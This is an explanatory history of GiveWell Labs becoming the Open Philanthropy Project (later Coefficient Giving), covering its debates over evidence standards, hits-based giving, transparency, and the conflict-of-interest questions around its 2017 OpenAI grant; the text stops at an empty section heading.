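# From GiveWell Labs to the Open Philanthropy Project: the 2014 renaming and the 2017 separation from GiveWell

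## GiveWell's original criteria and why it started GiveWell Labs

In September 2011 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator known for demanding strong evidence, opened a research arm called GiveWell Labs that could consider any kind of giving. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. On 1 June 2017 GiveWell finished separating the project into an independent organization under Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two founders. That organization has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

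GiveWell began with eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they asked private foundations to share what they had learned, and the foundations refused. Two of the eight, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began working on the search full time. Both were 26 and gave up six-figure incomes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Former Hedge-Fund Analysts Turn Attention to Charities* (2007).

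Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. GiveWell reported that the couple intended to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, Tuna wrote that she had read about GiveWell in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and met Karnofsky through a mutual friend. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, five months before Labs opened. That December, Good Ventures gave $750,000 to GiveWell's two highest-ranked charities and another $50,000, recorded in Good Ventures' *GiveWell — General Support*, towards GiveWell's running costs. It later paid most of the costs of Labs, so the main funder of Labs had a seat on the board that oversaw it. Most of the record of these years comes from GiveWell and Good Ventures, which both had a stake in how the changes looked.

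### Passive funding and proven cost-effectiveness

Two qualities marked GiveWell's recommendations from 2007 to 2011. The clearest definitions are in GiveWell's *Some history behind our shifting approach to research*, a blog post of July 2012. The funding was passive: GiveWell looked for the best existing organizations and directed donations to them with no strings attached. An active funder draws up its own strategy, treats charities as partners in carrying it out and restricts its donations accordingly. The opportunities also had to be "proven cost-effective", meaning that empirical evidence gave a donor reasonable confidence of changing lives for the better at a high rate of expected good per dollar. ("Expected" has its statistical sense: the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.)

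GiveWell required strong evidence. It started from scepticism about any charity's claims and put essentially no weight on stories about individual beneficiaries, as it explained in *Our principles for assessing evidence*. It wanted reason to believe that the program itself had caused any improvement, and that further donations would produce similar results. Randomized trials, which select at random who receives a program, are a leading way to establish the cause.

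Insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria, met that standard. GiveWell (2011) relied mainly on Lengeler's 2004 meta-analysis of 22 studies. The five that measured deaths together showed that nets averted 5.53 deaths per year for every 1,000 children protected, or one for every 181 children. The review article *Essential interventions for child health* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 7.7. GiveWell also worried that the trials had been run with unusual care (in one, staff reminded mothers every week how to use the net), so it compared them with household surveys from large distributions and found broadly similar rates of use.

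A net cost under $10 to buy and deliver, and GiveWell assumed that it covered 1.8 people for just over two years. By rough arithmetic, protecting one person for a year costs less than $3, and protecting 181 children for a year costs about $500. GiveWell thought estimates of this kind were too optimistic, because distributors give nets to whole communities and most of the people under them are not small children, the group most likely to die of malaria. Its own estimate was just under $2,300 per life saved. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives a higher range of about $3,000 to $8,000, depending on the location.

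A passive donor still needed a charity to give to. GiveWell examined hundreds of charities in 2011 and named two top charities in *Top charities for holiday season 2011* (2011). The Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies nets to partners who distribute them, came first. GiveWell cited its track record, openness, concrete plans and "room for more funding", meaning whether a charity can put extra money to good use. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats children for intestinal worms, came second.

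### The launch of GiveWell Labs

When GiveWell announced Labs on 8 September 2011, it described two constraints it wanted to escape. It had been disqualifying charities that fell outside the fields it had picked in advance. It also had to recommend charities without knowing how much money donors would give them, so it could recommend only those that could use almost any amount. Labs could support any opportunity "no matter what form and what sector", including a single project with a fixed price. GiveWell planned to spend about 25% of its research time on Labs and the rest on its existing search for international aid charities. Donors had committed at least $1 million before Labs had chosen anything to fund.

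GiveWell said it started GiveWell Labs to find better giving opportunities and to become useful to people giving a million dollars or more. GiveWell influenced more $100 donors than $10,000 donors, but far fewer than 100 times as many, so the larger donors supplied most of the money. Even larger donors usually wanted to fund whole projects, and GiveWell had none to offer them from its standard research. GiveWell admitted that a funder open to everything risks giving on whims, but argued that the choice of field might matter more than any later decision, and that a newcomer to giving cannot tell in advance which field is best.

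In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) listed "upside", the potential to go extremely well, as his first criterion for choosing projects, and remarked that delivering bed nets by established methods had little of it. The second was a high likelihood of success, and a project needed to be strong on only one of the two. Evidence had become one of several ways for a project to qualify, though the full case against requiring it came years later.

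### The argument from diminishing returns

Within a year GiveWell had concluded that it had little left to find in the other three quarters of its research. It explained why in the July 2012 post. Only a small number of interventions had strong evidence that would hold from one place to another, and nearly all of them were in global health and nutrition. Few charities concentrated on those interventions, partly because governments usually deliver them at large scale and big funders often deal with governments directly. Three years of intensive searching had turned up two charities that did this work and were open to scrutiny, and GiveWell did not expect to find more in the near future.

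GiveWell also offered an explanation for the scarcity. It had assumed that charities, like companies, would set their own plans and then look for backers. But when it asked charities what they would do with more unrestricted money, many listed several possibilities and asked which one GiveWell preferred. GiveWell inferred that funders often set the agenda. Unlike a company, which eventually loses its customers if its plan is bad, a funder with a bad plan faces only the consequences it chooses to impose on itself. If funders often set the agenda, a donor may have to wait a long time for charities with good plans of their own.

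Two readers objected in the comments. Eric Friedman asked why GiveWell should become one more donor with an agenda when it could help good charities escape other donors' agendas. He pointed to UNICEF, which allocates its unrestricted money by a formula based on child mortality, child population and national income. Karnofsky replied that he would gladly fund such a charity if he were convinced it would use the money well. But he said large charities seemed to have become optimized for raising money and carrying out donors' wishes, and might lack the people to make their own plans.

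Ian Turner questioned how a few large donors could be in charge when individuals had given $212 billion to American charity in 2010, 73% of non-governmental spending. Karnofsky answered that much of this money never went to foreign aid, where he believed government and individual giving were about equal, though he had not looked it up. Turner also recalled that Karnofsky had once called restricted grants a financial fiction, since a charity can move its other money around. Karnofsky thought a large funder could test for this by funding some proposals, declining others and seeing which of the declined ones went ahead anyway.

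He conceded in the same reply that a fair amount of the explanation was speculation, which seems right. GiveWell had seen for itself that the kind of charity it wanted was scarce, but it was guessing at the reason. The scarcity alone is enough to justify looking elsewhere, while the case for GiveWell setting its own agendas depends heavily on that guess.

### Three objections, and Singer's worry

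A month earlier, on 22 June 2012, GiveWell had published the complaints it was hearing, with replies, in *Objections and concerns about our new direction*.

Some people worried that GiveWell would become less objective. An evaluator that only recommends unrestricted gifts can seem like a neutral third party, but one that designs projects may come to prefer its own. GiveWell promised to distinguish clearly on its website between recommended charities and projects it had designed, so that donors could choose to follow only the recommendations in which it had no stake. It added that it greatly preferred unrestricted funding and might never make a restricted grant. Separating the two on the website does less to prevent staff from spending too much time on their own designs, a risk GiveWell acknowledged. One commenter, Dean Echenberg, said that GiveWell's unique advantage was the absence of even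 an apparent conflict of interest, and that it was about to lose this advantage. Karnofsky replied that the shift was at an early stage and open to discussion, but this did not rebut Echenberg's objection.

Others thought GiveWell would spread itself too thin and should "stick to [its] knitting". GiveWell replied that people had come to it for a different approach to giving, and that it had never been expert in global health. It was not confident that global health was the best cause, and it would never find out without investigating other causes. It was also hiring, and expected to spend at least as much time on global health over the following few years as it had over the previous few.

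The third complaint was that GiveWell would become less systematic and less open in fields where results are hard to measure, such as meta-research, the study and improvement of research. GiveWell called this a real risk but answered that it could still publish its reasoning and key assumptions. It added that its case for transparency across philanthropy would be weak if it were transparent only where results were easiest to measure. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that GiveWell would succeed.

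Peter Singer, whose book had led Tuna to GiveWell, commented in July that he was concerned GiveWell was turning away from the work that had made its reputation. He wanted it to evaluate specific projects inside the major aid organizations. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell was beginning to do this, and that funding specific projects meant accepting restricted grants.

The exchange shows that GiveWell was proposing two changes at once, and that a supporter could want one without the other. If GiveWell paid UNICEF to run a proven nutrition program, it would no longer be a passive funder, but it would still be requiring proof. The shortage of suitable charities is a strong argument for that step. Giving up the requirement for proof as well depends on believing that better opportunities lie where the evidence is thin, and in 2012 GiveWell had few results to support that belief.

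### The board's decision in August 2012

GiveWell's staff laid the choice before the board in a memo in July. They listed five options:

1. Keep both criteria, accept few new finds, and either shrink GiveWell or study the existing top charities more deeply.
2. Relax one criterion only: either give no-strings support to less proven organizations, or fund proven interventions actively.
3. Relax both.
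4. Relax both for one part of GiveWell with capped hours, which was the Labs approach.
5. Relax both, but give high priority to keeping enough opportunities under the old criteria to absorb what donors wanted to give to them.

The staff preferred the fifth. They noted that some donors saw GiveWell as "standing above the fray" and might trust it less once it made more subjective judgments, which was a reason to keep both criteria. But they believed that the best opportunities might well not fit those criteria and that relaxing both would appeal to major funders, and they were personally more excited by new areas. They wrote only one line about relaxing just one criterion, which would have met Singer's request, saying that it might bring some of the benefits without the drawbacks.

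GiveWell's staff wrote that they would have faced the same choice without Good Ventures' money, since they had been considering project funding as early as February 2011. That date is weaker evidence than it seems, because Good Ventures' *Teaming Up With GiveWell* says Tuna and Moskovitz also met GiveWell in early 2011. But there was a shortage of top charities regardless of who provided the money, and Labs openly aimed to appeal to large donors from the start.

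By June 2012 the two organizations had agreed to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped. GiveWell said they kept a common list of priorities, divided the work and were experimenting with screening job candidates together. The board memo listed a full merger as one possible arrangement, although neither side had proposed it. Sharing staff looked most efficient, but the memo warned that a merger would raise hard questions of authority and that closer ties would make it harder for GiveWell to control its research agenda and to be seen as controlling it.

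The board of GiveWell, whose legal name is The Clear Fund, met on 9 August, and GiveWell published the uncut audio (GiveWell, *Clear Fund Board Meeting*, 2012). The outcome was the one the staff preferred. GiveWell would keep finding enough opportunities for individual donors while its research became more like a foundation's. It would work closely with Good Ventures without merging with it or becoming its consultant.

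When GiveWell (2012) announced these conclusions in September, a commenter named Sam said that GiveWell had "basically merged with GV [Good Ventures] in all but name". Karnofsky disagreed, saying that the two would work together only as far as their missions overlapped, and that no common authority could decide for both if they parted ways. Sam doubted that their missions would diverge much. Legal control did stay separate, but the two were closely tied in practice. GiveWell later disclosed that Good Ventures had come to hold the lease on their shared office and donated GiveWell's share of it.

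In the September post, GiveWell also said that it no longer found it helpful to keep a "bright line" between Labs and its traditional research, as it had intended. Most of its research capacity was going into work that was experimental in some sense, either because it might involve funding specific projects or because it lay outside direct aid. A year earlier, GiveWell had planned to spend a quarter of its research capacity on Labs. It kept the list of top charities distinct and promised to keep telling donors which recommendations met the old standard. In its plans for 2013, GiveWell again weighed time for charities that met its "traditional criteria" against time for GiveWell Labs, and guessed that the best opportunities lay outside the traditional work.

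## The 2014 renaming: a new brand inside the same organization

On 20 August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Only the public name, logo and website changed that day. The team stayed the same, as did the legal entities that employed it and held the money. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, wrote that the project was "currently only a brand" and that its staff still belonged formally to either GiveWell or Good Ventures. Good Ventures, in *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project*, called the new name a better way to communicate about the work "rather than a change in our process".

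At first, the Open Philanthropy Project's website offered only a basic overview and often sent readers to GiveWell or Good Ventures for more. When the partners wanted a fuller site, Good Ventures paid half the cost with a $56,250 grant in January 2015, recorded in its *GiveWell — Open Philanthropy Project Website Construction*. The grant went to GiveWell because the project was not an organization that could receive one.

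Even so, the organization now dates its launch to 2014. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that 2024 marked ten years since Open Philanthropy's launch.

### Why GiveWell wanted a new name and put off a split

A few months before the renaming, GiveWell wrote in its plans for 2014 that it tentatively expected Labs to become a separate organization one day, probably with its own budget and staff. It was worried about its reputation. GiveWell believed it had built a valuable brand on thorough research and copious evidence, but it wanted Labs to back risky projects and not avoid controversial ones. After reflecting on its press coverage, it thought this could well damage trust in its traditional work unless it clearly separated the two.

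GiveWell also expected Labs and its top charities to attract different donors. Labs would suit rich donors who could give it a lot of attention, or people who already trusted the staff and shared their outlook. The top charities would suit individuals without the time to weigh "soft" arguments. GiveWell planned to start asking its major supporters which they preferred to fund. It did not promise to follow their answers, but it warned that if very few preferred the traditional work, it might give that work a lower priority than planned. This warning was relevant to complaints made in 2012 that GiveWell was leaving its proper job.

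GiveWell also wanted a new name because it found it hard to explain that Good Ventures was an equal partner in something called GiveWell Labs. It thought a neutral name might help bring in other major philanthropists, too.

In the August announcement, Karnofsky explained that the partners wanted a name that did not belong to either of them, and that the project was "evolving into something extremely different" (Good Ventures wrote "quite different") from the search for evidence-backed charities. Neither partner mentioned the danger of controversy in its announcement, but both referred readers to the earlier plan, in which GiveWell had discussed it bluntly.

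A new name gives limited protection when the same organization runs both projects and reports on both in the same blog. GiveWell presented the renaming as a first step and had two reasons for going no further in 2014. First, it did not think it could manage a split yet. It began the year with 11 full-time staff, and by its own later account, Hassenfeld had joined most calls with charities throughout 2013 and carefully reviewed the written work on every charity. Second, it wanted to be able to move people between the projects because it could not predict what each would need. It had already misjudged this in 2013, when it planned to put most of its research time into Labs but did not. Karnofsky attributed the shortfall to faster hiring than expected and to work that was too exploratory for most junior staff.

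### Two meanings of "open"

Karnofsky gave the word "open" two meanings. The project was open to many possible causes and would choose those where its money could do the most good. It was also open about its work, so that other donors could build on what it learned. Good Ventures added that this openness extended to the project's shortcomings.

Twenty-two days later, Karnofsky's *Challenges of Transparency* (2014) described at length how hard the second kind of openness was. He wrote that he no longer found it mysterious that foundations say so little about their giving. Few readers check every footnote. They pick a claim that surprises them and trace its support, so a few careless pages can destroy a funder's credibility everywhere else. Before publishing most pages, GiveWell therefore had someone who had not worked on them check their statements. Staff also had to make clear which of their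 beliefs rested on evidence and which were guesses, because even a simple-looking grant involves much guesswork.

Honest reporting was harder when other people's reputations were involved. A report on a disappointing grant can make the grantee look bad, and good organizations may stay away from a funder if that risk seems too great. GiveWell let grantees comment on drafts, sometimes for months, and retract private information. A charity under consideration for the top list could often withdraw even after seeing a draft review, and GiveWell would then publish only that it had declined to participate. GiveWell was also generally reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee very uncomfortable. These terms seem reasonable, but they probably make the public record more favorable to grantees than the private one, and an outsider cannot tell by how much.

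Karnofsky still thought openness was worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Writing things up improved the staff's thinking, partly because grantees corrected the staff's mistakes. It also let readers test the reasoning and helped new donors learn about a field with little public discussion. He called transparency "a costly but essential goal", but added that GiveWell would seriously consider no longer emphasizing it if that seemed likely to do more good.

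Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains that staff occasionally wrote very little about a grant, either to save time or for reasons such as the grantee's unease about what staff would write. They wanted to be able to do this without making the grant look extremely unusual. This protects grantees, but readers cannot tell from a short entry whether a problem was left out.

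### Choosing causes, then looking for people

Before the renaming, the team had already set its main goal for 2014, which was to make "substantial commitments" to causes in two broad categories, U.S. policy and global catastrophic risks (threats such as pandemics that could do enormous damage worldwide). Karnofsky expected each commitment to involve at least one staff member spending much of their time on the cause for several years, and a readiness to spend $5 million to $30 million a year. He therefore doubted that the team could take on more than one to three causes in each category.

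*Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) described where the search stood in October. Shayna Strom, who had joined GiveWell from the White House in June, was investigating labor mobility and criminal justice reform, the leading candidates in U.S. policy. Howie Lempel was studying biosecurity and geoengineering, the leading candidates among catastrophic risks, and oversaw a lighter investigation of risks from artificial intelligence. Good Ventures had made some grants in the U.S. policy areas, largely to learn what giving there would be like.

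In GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project*, a March 2015 progress review, Karnofsky wrote that the team had not made its commitments in the form it had planned because its thinking had changed. Instead of committing heavily to a few causes in advance, the project would keep a longer list of priorities and wait for a strong grant opportunity or a strong candidate in one of them. Much now depended on finding program officers, specialists who would each lead the grantmaking in one cause. The project gave itself six months to make at least one major grant or specialist hire in each of its two main categories, and acknowledged that it might well fail. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, it hired two people in U.S. policy, Chloe Cockburn and Lewis Bollard, when it had aimed for one.

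Scientific research went worse. Karnofsky worked with six junior scientific advisors and found that the scientists they most wanted to hear from were often unwilling to talk, or to talk candidly about what needed money. People in U.S. policy had been easier to talk to, since many saw educating the public as part of their job. To free up time, the project postponed its work on global health and development. Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell's top charities were already outstanding options for donors who cared mainly about that field, and that he was "not highly confident" the project would find better ones. GiveWell had started Labs partly on the hunch that the best opportunities lay outside its old criteria, and the postponement delayed testing that hunch in the field it knew best.

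### One staff and two reputations

By March 2015 GiveWell had 18 full-time staff, five of whom worked mainly on the Open Philanthropy Project. The other thirteen did a mixture of top charities work and tasks that served both projects, such as administration and checking content before publication. GiveWell divided its payroll costs roughly evenly between the two projects. It still valued being able to move staff between them, and hoped Hassenfeld might eventually have time for the Open Philanthropy Project.

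A year after the renaming, GiveWell reported that the new name had not ended the confusion. When staff contacted people about the project, those people often Googled the staff, found GiveWell, and came away with the wrong idea of what the project wanted to fund. GiveWell had renamed Labs partly to protect its own reputation from a controversial project, but its reputation for proven charities was now misleading the project's contacts. Staff began using openphilanthropy.org email addresses more consistently, and GiveWell planned to launch separate new websites that spring and begin discussing what two organizations might look like.

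GiveWell hoped to attract other large donors, and in April 2015 it announced that Kaitlyn Trigger and her fiancé Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, had committed $750,000 over two years. A tenth would go towards GiveWell's costs for the project, and the rest would be spread across all the project's grants. Trigger got a desk in the office and expected to be there about two days a week. The commitment is weak evidence that the neutral name helped, because the couple had proposed the arrangement themselves after meeting Tuna. It was also small compared with the $5 million or more a year that Karnofsky had in mind for a single cause.

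### "Open Philanthropy" and "Coefficient Giving"

The first promise the project scaled back was to be open about everything. By March 2015 its public write-ups already lagged well behind its private investigations. Eighteen months later, in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) gave up the aim of explaining nearly every decision. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and they still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. Publishing too much about policy work could also help a grantee's opponents anticipate the grantee's moves.

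GiveWell looks for opportunities it can justify with public information that anyone can verify. The project had dropped that requirement, which gave it far more to choose from but made its choices much harder to explain. The two senses of "open", being open to many kinds of giving and being open about its reasoning, were therefore in conflict from the start. The project stopped writing in detail about every grant, although it still listed nearly all of them in a public database. Karnofsky also began to avoid the word "transparency", which he thought suggested too strongly that the project would share everything.

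Open Philanthropy dropped "Project" from its name around December 2019, according to the EA Forum wiki page *Coefficient Giving*. An entry in Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts* dated 18 December that year has the shorter name in its title. The organization does not seem to have explained the change. It had been legally independent for two and a half years and had more than 40 people, so "project" may have sounded too small.

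On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains why. For most of its history the organization had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and many outsiders treated the two as the same. That was becoming less accurate. The organization reported directing more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations. Many staff felt that the name no longer quite fit, because the "radical transparency" of the early years, when they published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, had not scaled well. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", the term for a number that multiplies another quantity.

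The main complaint is similar to the one from 2014, when the name gave GiveWell too much of the credit for joint work, except that this time outsiders gave all the credit to Good Ventures. Dropping "GiveWell" from the name had not brought in many other donors. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky wrote that close partnerships with outside donors were still rare and not a major priority. The newest, with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, was starting at about $5 million a year. Berger wrote in 2025 that helping many donors had been the original vision. The 2014 plan partly supports this, but the organization did not make it a priority for most of the following decade.

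The 2014 renaming was partly meant to protect GiveWell's reputation, but this was no longer a reason in 2025 because the two organizations had long since separated. Unlike the 2014 renaming, the 2025 one also came with a practical change. Coefficient Giving turned its programs into funds that other donors can join, modeled on its Lead Exposure Action Fund. Twelve partners had together committed more than $125 million to that fund to reduce lead poisoning.

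## Hits-based giving and the standard of evidence it set aside

By early 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project was making grants that could not have met GiveWell's test of proven cost-effectiveness. Karnofsky (2016) defended this approach on 4 April in *Hits-based giving*, writing that the project would support work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a few enormous successes, or "hits", make up for the failures, as in venture capital.

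He had not always thought so. Five months later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and a much longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he described how his views had changed. In 2007 he had believed that people rarely find ideas that work by reasoning alone, and that they need feedback from trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting, many times over. Charities had little useful feedback, and he hoped GiveWell would improve this with measurement and scepticism. Then he read more history. A scan of 100 claimed philanthropic successes impressed him more than he had expected, and institutions such as Bell Labs seemed to have produced great value with very little competition or accountability. He still thought feedback was powerful, but no longer thought it indispensable.

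### From expected value to risky grants

Karnofsky's argument starts from the goal of doing as much good as possible on average. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the project would consider them equally promising.

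This alone gives no reason to prefer risk, as Karnofsky said. His case for a portfolio of long shots also relied on claims about the world. One was that philanthropy had sometimes succeeded on such a scale that a funder with one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession with no way of predicting whether they would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

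He also thought philanthropists were better placed to take such risks than governments, which have more money but must justify their spending to a wide audience, or investors, who need a profit. A philanthropist can back an unpopular idea and wait decades for results.

The claim most relevant to GiveWell's standard is that good evidence usually takes a sustained, well-funded effort to produce, so an idea with strong evidence has probably already attracted other funders, and one more will add little. Work on policy or scientific research is also hard to test in advance. GiveWell's own top charity is a counterexample, since bed nets had been tested in many trials and the Against Malaria Foundation could still use more money. But GiveWell had found only two charities like that in three years, so the claim may well hold as a rule of thumb.

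### Seven rules to drop, and what to put in their place

Karnofsky listed seven principles that he considered sound for many decisions but wrong for this kind of giving. A funder looking for hits should not:

- require strong evidence before funding something;
- seek a high probability of success;
- defer to experts or conventional wisdom, though it should know what they think;
- avoid controversy or adversaries;
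- expect to justify itself fully in writing;
- put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual "bubbles";
- avoid looking overconfident and underinformed, even though there is some real risk of being so.

He tested each rule by asking whether it would have discouraged something like the Green Revolution or the pill. He thought governments and other funders had neglected research on the pill because it was highly controversial. He also worried that having to justify grants in writing might make staff avoid good ones they dreaded explaining. The project therefore had staff argue for grants in internal documents, which other people turned into public pages after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

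To keep a hits-based funder from backing whatever excited it, Karnofsky proposed checking that a problem was important, neglected and tractable, and asking how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm it would do if it was misguided. He wanted Open Philanthropy to understand a field deeply, or to trust someone who did, and to know the other funders well enough to tell whether they had good reasons for passing something over. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. He thought strong leaders should get money with few or no conditions, which preserved something of GiveWell's old passive funding.

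At a research event in June 2017 (transcript in GiveWell 2017), Karnofsky said that he and Tuna approved every grant, but a program officer needed to convince them fully about only half of the money. For another 40%, they had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go to grants that made no sense to them at all.

Karnofsky admitted that this approach might look arrogant to outsiders, and he named three ways a funder making bold bets should differ from an arrogant one. It should state its doubts rather than be certain it is right; work hard to learn the case against its ideas rather than jump to conclusions on little information; and keep to ordinary ethics rather than deceive or coerce people because it thinks the end justifies the means. These are good rules, and outsiders can partly check whether a funder follows them, but a funder could follow all three and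 still pick bad grants.

### How slowly failure teaches

Karnofsky did not take the $1 million example any further, but the comparison depends heavily on a guess about the risky grant's chance of success. If that chance is 10%, both grants cost $2,000 per death prevented. If it is 5%, the risky grant prevents only 250 deaths on average, at $4,000 each. An error of five percentage points in the guess can therefore make a grant that is half as good as the safe one look equally good.

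A funder will be slow to correct that guess from results. If ten independent bets each have a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If the true chance is 5%, all ten will fail about 60% of the time. A funder therefore learns fairly little from ten straight failures, since they are less than twice as likely at 5% as at 10%. At a true chance of 10%, the probability of every bet failing doesn't drop below one in twenty until there are 29 bets.

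Even this assumes that the funder can recognize a hit. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, reported that the project had meant to review every grant in depth and publish the results, but dropped the plan because tracking single grants "isn't very informative" when most are long shots. Staff would instead phone grantees about every six months. Few advocacy or field-building grants had clearly succeeded or failed. One of the clearer disappointments was a program to bring Haitian farmers to seasonal jobs in the United States, which placed 58 people against a goal of 150. The project did not renew the grant, but after it ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 visas for Haitian farmers.

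Forecasts offer a quicker check. Staff can attach probabilities to nearer events, such as a grantee hiring analysts within three months, and see how often they are right. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 of these forecasts, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Events that staff thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them. Events they rated below 10%, with an average forecast of 6%, happened 12% of the time, so if anything staff underestimated the chances of unlikely events. The overall Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

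That is modestly better than chance, and most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes to make. Forecasters usually scored their own predictions, and about half of the predictions concerned events no more than two years away. These results provide little evidence about whether anyone can distinguish a 10% chance of a Green Revolution from a 5% chance.

### Nobody has counted the misses

In a footnote, Karnofsky himself raised an obvious weakness of the historical premise, which is that people remember the philanthropists whose bets succeeded and forget the rest. He answered that he had not picked his examples from a huge field, since each of these funders would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of the prominent ones interested in their issue. This helps a little, but it addresses only how he chose the funders. It doesn't show how many risky grants they and others made for each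 hit, or how much those grants cost.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Peter Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, called the approach plausible but worried that, with poor selection, it could amount to giving at random. To test it, he suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by everything they had spent. He would be pretty convinced if the result was close to that for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. He offered $1,500 to whoever did the work.

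By March 2017 he had a volunteer, a larger fee of $2,000 and a more careful design. Two judges would rank 40 grants from ten large aid funders, five that favored risky bets and five that favored proven programs, without knowing who had made each grant. In August he reported that the project was not feasible in that form because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000. Nobody seems to have completed such a count since.

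Karnofsky had reached much the same view. When someone at the June 2017 event asked whether hits-based giving had the better record, he answered, "I don't know which one is better." He thought there were enough big hits to make it worth trying, but that nobody could work out the return because the failures were too hard to find. This is a much weaker claim than most readers would take from the Green Revolution story, but it supports an experiment, which is how he described the project. Another audience member pointed out that GiveWell itself had estimated about a one-in-five chance that one of its deworming charities was having the hoped-for effect. Karnofsky agreed that the two approaches were better seen as ends of a spectrum.

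### Friends, housemates and the OpenAI grant

Without strong evidence, a funder depends heavily on the judgment of people it trusts, and in 2016 many of those people were friends. Karnofsky wrote that he and many of his colleagues belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement trying to do the most good it can, and that he shared a house with people who had similar interests. He would not ask his friends to stay out of decisions, since that would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If a few projects account for most of the good a funder does, losing one of them could mean doing much less good.

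Karnofsky agreed that such ties greatly raised the risk of bias. Staff were to tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counterarguments, ask how a relationship might be distorting their view, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. Key staff were also supposed to understand the main issues for themselves where practical. He thought bias would be a major problem for a funder seeking the best-evidenced opportunities, but that the drawbacks were "less clear" for one seeking hits. It seems more likely that bias is worse for a funder seeking hits, because readers can't check a program officer's hunch against trials as they can GiveWell's evaluations.

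The largest test of hits-based giving came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017), still part of GiveWell, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records the same award. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week.

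OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the project replied with this larger proposal. It justified the proposal mainly by the partnership and only secondarily by the money. It wanted influence inside a leading AI research group, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. On the grant page, the project also mentioned that it had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might be dangerous.

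Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of the page that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had based its view of which laboratories mattered "in large part" on its technical advisors' opinions, and these two worked for the laboratory receiving the grant. Karnofsky, who was taking the board seat, was also one of the two people who gave final approval to grants.

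Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the project's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the public backing of a funder known for worrying about AI risk was more useful to OpenAI than money. When an audience member at the June event asked whether OpenAI might directly contribute to a bad outcome, Karnofsky called the grant a "big risky swing" and did not claim to have no concerns. He said the project knew how to fund academics but had no way to influence industry, since it could not make a grant to Google Brain. He doubted that safety research was in a race with research that makes AI more powerful, because he expected safety problems to become easier to study as powerful AI came closer. He had also consulted the people he considered most knowledgeable and most worried, including two research institutes focused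 on AI risk.

By his own three criteria, this was a bold bet rather than an arrogant one, because the project stated its doubts, sought out critics and disclosed the ties. It was also right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important. Whether the board seat made OpenAI safer is unclear. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a later forum discussion, noted how difficult it is to establish what would have happened on a board without a particular member. It is equally hard to rule out the worst plausible case, that the grant gave money and respectability to a dangerous project.

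Readers could at least see the relationships and judge for themselves. This ended for new grants in August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with and edited the 2016 post to match.

### The current version

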